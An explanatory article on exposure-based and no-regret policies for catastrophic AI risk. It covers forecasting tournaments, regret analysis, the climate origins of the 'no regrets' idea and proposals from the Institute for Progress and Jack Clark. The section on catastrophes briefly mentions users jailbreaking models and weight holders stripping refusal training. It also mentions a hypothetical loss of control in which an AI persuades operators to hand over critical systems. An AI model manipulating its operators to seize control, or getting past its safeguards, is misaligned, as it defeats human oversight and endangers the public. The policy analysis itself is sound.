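# Exposure-based and no-regret policies for catastrophic AI risk

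## What it means to limit exposure instead of predicting

Exposure-based and no-regret policies prepare for catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) without first settling how likely those catastrophes are or when they might come. They differ from the many arguments for action on AI that start from a forecast, such as a date by which very capable systems will exist or a percentage chance that they will cause a disaster. Some of the policies fix in advance what a developer must do if its models acquire a dangerous ability. Others fund defences that people would want anyway, such as disease surveillance, or divide money and researchers among preparations for several possible futures. Exposure means how much people lose if a harmful event happens, as distinct from how likely the event is. A no-regret measure has benefits that exceed its costs even if the feared AI risk never materialises,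 and a low-regret measure has a small net cost in that case.

Such policies are appealing because forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained and skilled in predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. These numbers appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two Princeton researchers, who acknowledge that a new tournament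 or a differently worded question might give different results.

People also disagree about dates, partly because they are dating different things. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two researchers accepted that figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

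Governments and companies cannot wait for the debate to be settled, since firm evidence of an extinction-level danger might arrive too late to act on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy, recommend measures "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether the measures should also help if the risk is high. This question matters because a policy can easily meet the negligible-risk condition by being small.

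### The catastrophes in question

Mass-casualty misuse means that someone uses an AI system to kill a great many people. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes one way this could happen, in which a model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that far more people could make and release one. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but by 2024 users had found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that got around the refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) can also undo the refusal training.

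A large-scale cyberattack disables systems a country depends on, such as power or payments. The worry is that AI gives more people the skills to carry out such attacks and makes the attacks faster. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend and can no longer stop. Some tournament participants imagined an AI that persuaded the people running critical systems to hand over control of them.

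None of these three dangers has to end in extinction, and most of the policies aim at harms well short of it. The policies probably suit some of the dangers better than others. Epidemics and computer intrusions have long histories and known defences. The Princeton researchers could find no past event similar enough to loss of control to learn from, and it is harder to say what a society would stockpile against it.

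### Four quantities

Any decision about catastrophic AI risk involves the probability of the event, its timing, the loss if it happens, and how much a given measure would lower that loss. Public debate tends to reduce these to one figure, often p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Someone can report a p(doom) of 3% without estimating whether a vaccine programme or a licensing law would lower the loss.

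Another reader of the Princeton essay used asteroids to show why the gap matters. If humanity would certainly deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of an asteroid disaster is about zero, but people would still need to prepare to deflect one. Astronomers avoid this problem by calculating the odds assuming nobody intervenes. The reader argued that nobody can do this for AI, because there is no AI without human action and companies work on making their products controllable as part of normal business. Every estimate therefore contains some assumed amount of safety work, usually unstated, which makes it a poor guide to the value of additional safety work.

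The size of a loss is no easier to predict than its probability. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, argued in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008) that a forecaster may foresee a war and still have no idea how large it will be, because wars have no typical size. A war that has killed more than 5 million people should be expected to kill around 10 million or more, and one that has killed more than 500 million should be expected to kill a billion or more. A decision-maker can often cap the loss instead. A family that keeps no more than a tenth of its savings in any one bank knows the most it can lose from a single bank failure, even if it can't predict which banks will fail or when.

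### A flood wall

Suppose a homeowner beside a river is considering a low wall that would cost £9,000, last thirty years and cut the damage each flood does from £60,000 to £12,000. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Experts disagree about how often the river will flood.

| Estimated frequency of floods | Floods expected in thirty years | Expected saving | Saving minus cost of wall |
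|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 1.5 | £72,000 | £63,000 |
| Once in 100 years | 0.3 | £14,400 | £5,400 |
| Once in 160 years | 0.19 | £9,000 | £0 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.03 | £1,440 | −£7,560 |

If one expert expects a flood once in 20 years and another once in 100, their estimates differ fivefold, but both should advise building the wall. The householder only needs to know whether floods come more often than once in 160 years. That rate is the break-even probability, the probability of a threat above which one option does better on average than another. The year of the flood hardly matters either, because, leaving interest aside, the wall saves the same amount whether the flood comes in year 2 or year 28. But the wall must be standing before the flood comes, and it will have worn out by year 40.

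Bad forecasts are tolerable here only if the other two quantities are well known. If the wall leaks and saves only £12,000 a flood, the break-even point moves to once in 40 years, and the two experts disagree about whether to build. Experts can also disagree about a sound wall if their estimates are far enough apart, as the last row of the table shows. The tournament's estimates range from 12% to almost nothing, a wider spread than the first two experts'. The case for an expensive measure against AI risk can therefore still depend on whose forecast is right, while nearly everybody may accept a cheap one.

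The cost of a protective measure depends partly on how it is planned. *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), a guide from the UK Climate Impacts Programme, recommends fitting such measures during planned maintenance, when the labour is already paid for. If placing electrical sockets higher during a rewiring adds £500 to the bill and saves £10,000 in each flood over the next thirty years, the work breaks even if floods happen once every 600 years on average.

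Protection can also increase the loss it is meant to limit, because people may respond by putting more at risk. Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* warns that a hard sea defence can encourage building behind it, so that more stands in the water's path when the defence fails.

### Three families of proposal

An if-then commitment is a promise to have safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delay if they are not. In the Carnegie primer's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model. People who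 expect the capability soon can support the commitment because they expect it to bring safeguards soon, and people who expect the capability late or never can support it because they expect it to require little more than regular testing.

Investing in resilience means accepting that some attacks or accidents will get through. Resilience here is society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, as distinct from preventing its cause. This is close to the ecological sense in *Glossary P-Z* from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, which describes a resilient system as able to "absorb disturbances while retaining the same basic structure and ways of functioning". Faster vaccine production, for example, would help against a pathogen whether its source was an AI model, a laboratory leak or a bat. However, such everyday benefits can justify a programme only up to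 a certain size. Any spending beyond that has to be justified by the reduction in AI risk, which again requires a forecast of that risk.

A portfolio divides money or people among several lines of work, chosen to do acceptably across many futures. A funder who does not know whether transformative systems are three years away or thirty might fund both emergency measures that could be ready next year and basic research that needs a decade. One version, the barbell, concentrates resources in very safe options and a few high-risk, high-return bets, with little in between. Portfolios let a funder avoid choosing one future, but it is still hard to decide how much each future gets without some view of how likely it is.

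### Where the vocabulary comes from

The phrase "no regrets" comes from climate politics. In January 1989 James Baker, the new American secretary of state, told IPCC delegates that the world could probably not wait for all the uncertainties to be resolved, and that the first steps against global warming should be justified on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the standard example, since it would also cut dependence on foreign oil. The Los Angeles Times report of the speech, *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, does not contain the phrase, but *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, uses it for the occasion. By 1991 the phrase was in the title of a magazine article on the administration's proposals, *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991).

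*Framework Agreement on Climate Change* recounts that in the treaty negotiations that began that year, the American side made "no regrets" one of its three main principles and refused any targets or timetables for cutting carbon dioxide. The slogan could justify taking first steps while refusing to go further. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, had seen this problem at the 1989 meeting, where he said that efficiency was critically important but would not be enough by itself when fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy. The same objection could be raised against any AI policy that consists only of measures everybody would want anyway.

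The idea did better among engineers and planners adapting to a changing climate, who could not get the local projections they needed. The 1999 paper *Weathering climate change* already proposed flexibility and resilience as the response. The UKCIP guide defined no-regrets options as those that deliver net benefits whatever the extent of future climate change, and low-regrets options as those that cost relatively little and bring most of their benefit if the projected change arrives. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) listed no-regret strategies alongside reversible options, safety margins in new construction, softer measures such as long-term planning, and shorter decision horizons. In AI policy, the direct counterpart of a safety margin is the buffer, which is how far below the dangerous capability level the trigger of an if-then commitment is set.

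*Adaptation in the UK*, from the British climate economics centre CCCEP, examined flooding, water, food and ecosystems. It reported that no-regrets options were often available and that uncertainty forced a hard choice between potentially high-regret options in only a few cases. It is an open question whether AI policy has as many no-regrets options, since climate planners know what a flood is like and AI policymakers have no comparable experience of an AI catastrophe.

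Exposure and the barbell come from Taleb's writing on financial risk. His 2008 essay separates decisions that depend only on whether something happens, such as a bet on a football match, from those that depend on how large it is, such as an investment. It also separates domains where extremes hardly matter from those where a single case can outweigh all the rest. Adding the heaviest person alive to a sample of a thousand barely changes the total weight, but if Bill Gates were in the sample, he would have more wealth than everyone else combined. Taleb's fourth quadrant covers decisions that depend on size in domains dominated by extremes. In this quadrant, he advised people not to base decisions on statistical claims, and to change their exposure so that extreme events cannot affect them, which he called "clipping tails". He was writing about banks, but for purposes of decision he treated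 every case with unknown probabilities as prone to extremes, a rule that would include catastrophic AI risk.

Taleb's everyday illustrations are persuasive, perhaps too persuasive. Nobody needs evidence of a thief to lock a door, or evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse Russian roulette. But caution requires almost no sacrifice in either case. Pausing the development of a useful technology requires a large one, and his demand for evidence of safety does not settle how much to sacrifice.

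The *Glossary* of Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* describes the barbell as protecting assets from all sources of uncertainty while putting a small portion into high-risk strategies. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes the passage that puts 10% to 15% in extremely speculative bets and the rest in the safest assets an investor can find, so that no surprise can take more than the speculative part. This works for an investor because very safe assets exist. It is less clear what the safe part would be for someone funding AI safety research, where even the dependable lines of work may fail.

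### The question to ask at each step

Each of these methods is appealing because it is supposed to work without a particular forecast. Anyone designing or judging one can check which forecasts it removes and which it still needs. In the Carnegie primer, for example, the commitment takes effect whenever the capability appears, so supporters need not agree on a date. But the primer also lists as a benefit that a company can plan its safety work around the commitment, reasoning along the lines of "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years". The company therefore still has to estimate N to know when to start hiring the people who will build the safeguards.

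## Deciding how much weight a forecast can bear

Companies planning safeguards and governments deciding how much to spend on defences should ask what supports a forecast before relying on it. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy because they think these estimates lack adequate support, although they accept some other forecasts about AI.

They think a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would want to see their evidence. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

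### Three ways to support a probability

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a comparison group known as a reference class. A different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class for political events is harder. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that someone judging in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps judge whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main sources of uncertainty.

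They also concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected benchmarks from several classes for two outcomes, human extinction and AI capturing the resources available to humanity. So it is possible to derive estimates from history, but someone has to choose and weight the classes, and a sceptic who would have chosen differently has no reason to accept the result.

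Theory is a good basis for forecasting asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to collisions nobody has witnessed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and then making further assumptions about how much a brain uses. Even if their estimate is right, it would not help anyone judge whether people could control the system.

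The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the 2022 forecasting tournament as the best attempt so far to collect careful judgements, but the answers still varied widely. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half ranging from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, which is at most a third of the experts' median.

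Wide disagreement could mean that one group knew something the other did not, rather than that everyone was guessing. However, the participants had four months to share what they knew, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially changed the other's forecasts. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

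The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes the tournament report on a survey of 912 college graduates. When the organisers asked for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is hard to say which had the larger effect.

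An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's could still change the estimates a great deal.

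### What a track record can and cannot show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate of a rare event cannot earn trust in it through a good track record. In their thought experiment, forecaster F reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. G is badly wrong about rare events but right about everything else.

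If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, G makes an error on only one event in a hundred and loses very little each time, so luck on the other events outweighs the difference. They calculate that F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to have the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the figure is about a trillion.

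These figures assume that F and G forecast different sets of events. Most of the hundred million forecasts are needed to average out the luck of who got which events. If both forecasters answer the same questions, they score identically wherever they agree, and that luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, the number of questions needed under the logarithmic rule falls to about a hundred thousand. Only about a thousand of those concern events with a true chance below 1%, so an organiser who asked only about such events would need roughly a thousand questions.

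A simpler check is to count how many of a forecaster's unlikely events happen. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, at least one of them will happen about 95% of the time. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 such events, none of which happen, has probably been overestimating the chances.

So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error "empirically undetectable", because an organiser can detect it wherever there are plenty of rare events to ask about. Their conclusion about extinction still stands, though, because a good record on a thousand unlikely coups and bank failures would be evidence of skill at predicting those events, not extinction. They point out that nobody would believe a successful election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

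Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) raised similar doubts in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. It did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This might mean that the lower figures are better, but only if the people whose views they predicted have some knowledge of the subject.

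Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gave 0% to something that then happened, so cautious forecasters have a reason to lean upwards. They add in a footnote that a forecaster with a range of possible figures does best by reporting the mean. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten. The mean is about 1%, ten thousand times the forecaster's most likely figure. A person deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs the mean, so reporting it is less of a fault than it looks. However, almost all of that 1% comes from the one-in-ten case, which a reader can't tell from the final figure alone.

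Selection may also raise the figures, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. According to a reader of the tournament announcement who quoted the report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. This is a reason to doubt that the experts were typical of their fields, but it is weaker evidence that they were wrong, because some people join such a movement after finding its arguments convincing.

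### Evidence and legitimacy

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two claims that need separate tests. The first is that nobody has good grounds for any particular probability of extinction from AI. The second is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restricting open releases of AI models, which would impose a sacrifice on the people and companies that benefit from them.

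The strength of the evidence behind a forecast and the legitimacy of acting on it are separate questions. If a forecaster had a long and perfect record of predicting disasters but could not explain a single prediction, the evidence would be excellent, but officials could give the people whose business they were closing no reason except the forecaster's record. Conversely, a legislature might pass a cautious law on thin evidence, admit that the evidence is thin, and answer to voters for it. Better forecasting research would not settle whether that is legitimate.

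The claim about evidence holds up well for extinction. The claim about legitimacy is weaker because Narayanan and Kapoor apply it only to the case for restriction. The belief that the risk is small enough to run is also controversial, and the people a catastrophe would harm have something at stake too. They reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many people would agree, but governments do not always follow that rule. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to explain why AI should be treated more like ordinary software than like medicine.

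Their objection is also narrower than it may seem, because they say that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. A developer that voluntarily adopts an if-then commitment does not owe the public proof of the forecast behind it. The question of legitimacy arises when a government makes the commitment compulsory.

### Objections to setting the numbers aside

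Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. Some readers thought the uncertainty should count against these conclusions too, and one asked how the pair could be confident if nobody can estimate the risk. Their position could still be consistent, because people can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A doctor may know that a habit makes a disease more likely without knowing how common the disease is. But the doctor has studies comparing people with and without the habit, and there is nothing similar for restrictions on advanced AI.

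Even a government that does nothing finds it hard to avoid making assumptions about probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost £1 billion a year and halve the annual chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion. The expected savings exceed the cost if that chance is above 0.2% without the rule. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has estimated it.

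This argument is sound only if people agree about what the rule would do. A minister who thinks it would cut the annual chance of disaster by a hundredth should want it only if that chance is above 10%. One who thinks restrictions make disaster more likely should reject it at any probability. People can therefore reject the rule because they doubt its effects as easily as because they doubt the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor have both kinds of doubt.

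Defenders of forecasting add that people are easier to hold accountable when they give numbers. "Very unlikely" can mean 10% to one person and one in a million to another, so two people can agree on the words while their estimates differ 100,000-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor's call for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" is ambiguous in the same way. Some people would call a 0.01% chance of extinction negligible, but with eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800,000 deaths.

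Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the public does not understand the numbers consistently either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. Numbers do make forecasters accountable when a question can be settled by a set date. The tournament included many such questions, and the organisers have started to score them.

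### How forecasts of milestones have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a test or effects on the economy. Milestones occur often enough for a forecaster's good record to be informative, and a government preparing for economic disruption does not need to convince every reasonable person that its forecast is right. They worry mainly about how milestones are defined, as with the Metaculus question on parity, because exam results are a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers. They would like more forecasts of changes in employment or of military spending on AI, although these are harder to define and measure.

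When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability that each group assigned in 2022 to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
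| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters by more. These errors are not independent, because anyone who did not foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong on every row. The table may therefore reflect little more than one large surprise.

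The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so forecasters do not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A simple rule like "assume it will happen sooner" therefore cannot correct such forecasts.

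Individual participants failed to beat either of two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Because AI has not been changing slowly, this is a reason to be careful about extending its trends.

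Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who gave the tournament's extinction estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', since earlier research had found that forecasting specialists do better than subject experts. On the questions scored so far, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the superforecasters did worse on AI benchmarks. The scores don't justify preferring the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38% either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%.

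### Sorting forecasts by the weight they can bear

Two features of a forecast matter most to someone who has to act on it: how many similar cases there have been, and how soon people will find out whether it was right.

| Forecast | What supports it | What a planner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates of natural hazards | Records of past events, sometimes with physical theory | Set a budget, for events of roughly the sizes on record |
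| Capability trends over the next year or two | Repeated measurements and forecasts that others have scored | Schedule tests and safeguards, with time in hand in case progress is faster |
| Arrival dates for human-level AI | Long extrapolations and a disputed definition | Check that a plan is tolerable if the date is early and if it is late |
| Probability of extinction from AI | Personal judgement | Check whether a decision changes between the low and high estimates |

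For natural hazards, planners can check a guess against the historical record. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years. The friend thinks it would be overconfident to go as low as 1% and says 5%. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's attempt at humility gave an answer about 700 times too high. Planners can similarly use past outbreaks to estimate how often natural pandemics occur, but not how often someone will engineer one.

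Even a long record can be a poor guide to events far larger than any it contains. Researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks of that size occur. From this relationship, titotal calculated a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists would cause extinction in the next fifty years, but advised against taking the figure seriously. An attack that killed everyone would be about ten million times deadlier than the largest in the data. If the fitted line curved slightly downwards, the estimate could fall by a factor of a thousand or more, and the line's slope had varied over the fifty years. The same data would be a reasonable guide to attacks of the size that countries have already suffered.

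The tournament results suggest leaving a margin for surprise in forecasts of capability trends, with its size depending on how quickly capabilities are growing. Forecasts of arrival dates are less reliable than forecasts of short trends, because small errors add up over the years and people disagree about what counts as arrival.

An estimated probability of extinction is too weak a basis for setting a budget, but forecasters' disagreement about it can still be useful. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 nearer-term questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views about AI risk. Such questions can be answered within a few years, which avoids the long wait that makes extinction forecasts impossible to score.

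*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without disaster fits both a theory on which AI will destroy us and a theory on which it won't, and that the two sides can interpret the same news in opposite ways. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that capabilities are outrunning control, and the other that governments have had the warning they needed. This problem matters less if people say beforehand how each possible result would change their estimates, because they then can't choose the interpretation afterwards. If two people who put the risk at 0.1% and 10% agree in advance on what evidence would bring their estimates closer, a policymaker knows what to watch for.

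## Screening measures for low regret

Planners who screen for low regret ask how each candidate measure would turn out if the danger of AI catastrophe is real and if it is not. A government can do this even if it trusts no estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

A planner first lists the worlds that might turn out to be real. The shortest useful list for AI has two, one with a serious threat and one without. The planner then estimates each measure's benefits minus its costs in each world, compared with doing nothing, which scores zero. In the world without the threat, a no-regret measure scores above zero and a low-regret one at worst slightly below. The planner should also check the world with the threat, because a measure that is beneficial without the threat could still make matters worse if the threat is real.

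The remaining comparison is with the best option for the scenario that turns out to be real, and regret measures the gap. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) defines the regret of decision x in scenario i as the cost of x in i minus the lowest cost that any available decision has in i. An option can beat doing nothing in every scenario and still have a large regret in one of them. For example, clearing the gutters is sensible in any weather, but it has a large regret in a flood that only a wall would have stopped.

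None of these steps requires a probability, although the choice of worlds can imply one. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a critical paper on planning with scenarios, points out that a planner who leaves out a scenario as unlikely has already judged its likelihood. The list also affects what counts as low regret. If the worlds differ only in when powerful AI arrives, a measure can be useful in all of them and still waste money if AI turns out to be harmless.

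### The Institute for Progress list

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, assessed the letter for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They found reasonable evidence that companies were automating their research quickly, but much less about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They thought the government should prepare anyway, and proposed 23 "low-regret" measures that they said met five criteria. A measure should:

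- target only the AI development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

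Only the third criterion tests for regret, and its wording is loose. Read literally, it would allow a measure with clear benefits even if the costs were larger. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the imagined world lacks only automated AI research and the risks that come with it. Criminals in that world still use AI to break into computers, so a cyber defence programme would still be useful. A stricter planner would assume that AI adds nothing to existing dangers.

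IFP groups the recommendations into seven areas.

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about automated AI research | 2 | Companies publish how much research they delegate to AI |
| Government capacity | 3 | A larger budget for the federal centre that evaluates AI models |
| Strategy for managing risk | 1 | Guidelines for a period of very rapid improvement, including thresholds for action |
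| Verification technology | 6 | Prizes for ways of checking how a data centre uses its chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics |
| Extending the American lead | 7 | Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Preparing for international cooperation | 2 | Joint risk guidelines with China |

### Four recommendations against the criteria

The federal centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. This passes the third criterion easily. If automated research never became dangerous, the centre could still test models for cyber and biological risks on behalf of other agencies, and the government could lose no more than the budget. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion (an invented figure), the budget would pay for itself if the centre lowered the annual chance of disaster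 by about 1 in 12,000. The centre less clearly passes the fifth criterion, because IFP also wants it to place staff inside AI companies and sign contracts with them, and officials that close to a few firms might come to favour them. IFP calls $84 million a minimum and expects that managing a response to full automation would take substantially more, so the low-regret version of the centre is smaller than the version needed for that response.

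Prizes for verification technology cost even less. Rival companies or countries that agreed to limit dangerous research would need a way to check on each other without seeing confidential work. IFP suggests that funders specify a technical problem and pay only whoever solves it. An earlier series of competitions, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for speeding up a cryptographic technique, with average gains of 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold. Companies might use the verification technology even if the threat never appears, to prove to one another that they left certain dangerous data out of training. If the threat does appear, the technology reduces harm only if someone makes an agreement that relies on it. IFP also proposes a larger contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements using real hardware. This contest would be harder to call low-regret because a single large AI server system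 can cost over $3 million.

Expanding the electricity supply looks like an ordinary no-regret measure. IFP wants Congress to simplify grid connections and permits, partly because a new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. Households and factories would benefit whether or not AI becomes dangerous. The overall effect is less clear if AI does become dangerous. IFP reasons that more electricity would support more computing power, which would extend the American lead over China and give the US more time to manage the risks. Anyone who thinks the danger comes from rapid development itself would expect the extra computing power to bring it closer, and would count that as a harm. The third criterion cannot settle this disagreement because it covers only the case where the risks prove unlikely.

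Tighter export controls fit the criteria worst. IFP says that existing controls give the US about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months in model capabilities. Closing the gaps in the controls could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. IFP describes the benefits for national security and negotiations but does not estimate the costs. These would include lost sales for American and allied manufacturers, friction with the allies whom the US would press to join in, and the chance that China would retaliate or build up its own industry faster. IFP does argue that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American organisations. This suggests that chipmakers could sell the same chips elsewhere, at least for now, but IFP does not argue the same about chipmaking equipment.

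The controls also restrict harmless uses of computing as well as dangerous ones, which is hard to reconcile with the first criterion. Under the fourth, they favour the US over China whatever either country does about safety. They protect the more cautious side only if the country in front uses its lead to be careful. IFP expects that a lead would let American companies move computing power into safety research and commercial products, but the controls would not require them to. The value of a lead also depends on dangerous capabilities arriving while it lasts, and IFP itself expects such capabilities to spread widely eventually, as training becomes more efficient. Tighter controls may still be worth adopting, but the case for them depends on forecasts about timing and about what American companies would do with a longer lead.

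### Clark's two lists

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had already worried about relying on such measures. Clark (2025) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, that everything he had advocated so far would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He had called for independent testing of AI models, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity generation, and better security at leading AI companies. He described these as minimal "no regret" actions.

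Clark contrasted them with actions that people would probably regret if powerful AI came late. One was security so strict that it made work at AI companies extremely unpleasant. It might prevent theft or sabotage in the next two years, but over a longer period it would slow technical progress, and companies might abandon it as too onerous. Another was a legal requirement for outsiders to test models before release, which would add friction to development and could provoke a backlash like the one against the California bill SB 1047 in 2024. He also considered publicising specific ways to misuse AI. If the predicted misuse never came, policymakers might ignore later warnings, and the publicity could give somebody the idea.

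Clark feared that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought the no-regret actions would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if they did. The only solution he offered was more open discussion of the trade-offs.

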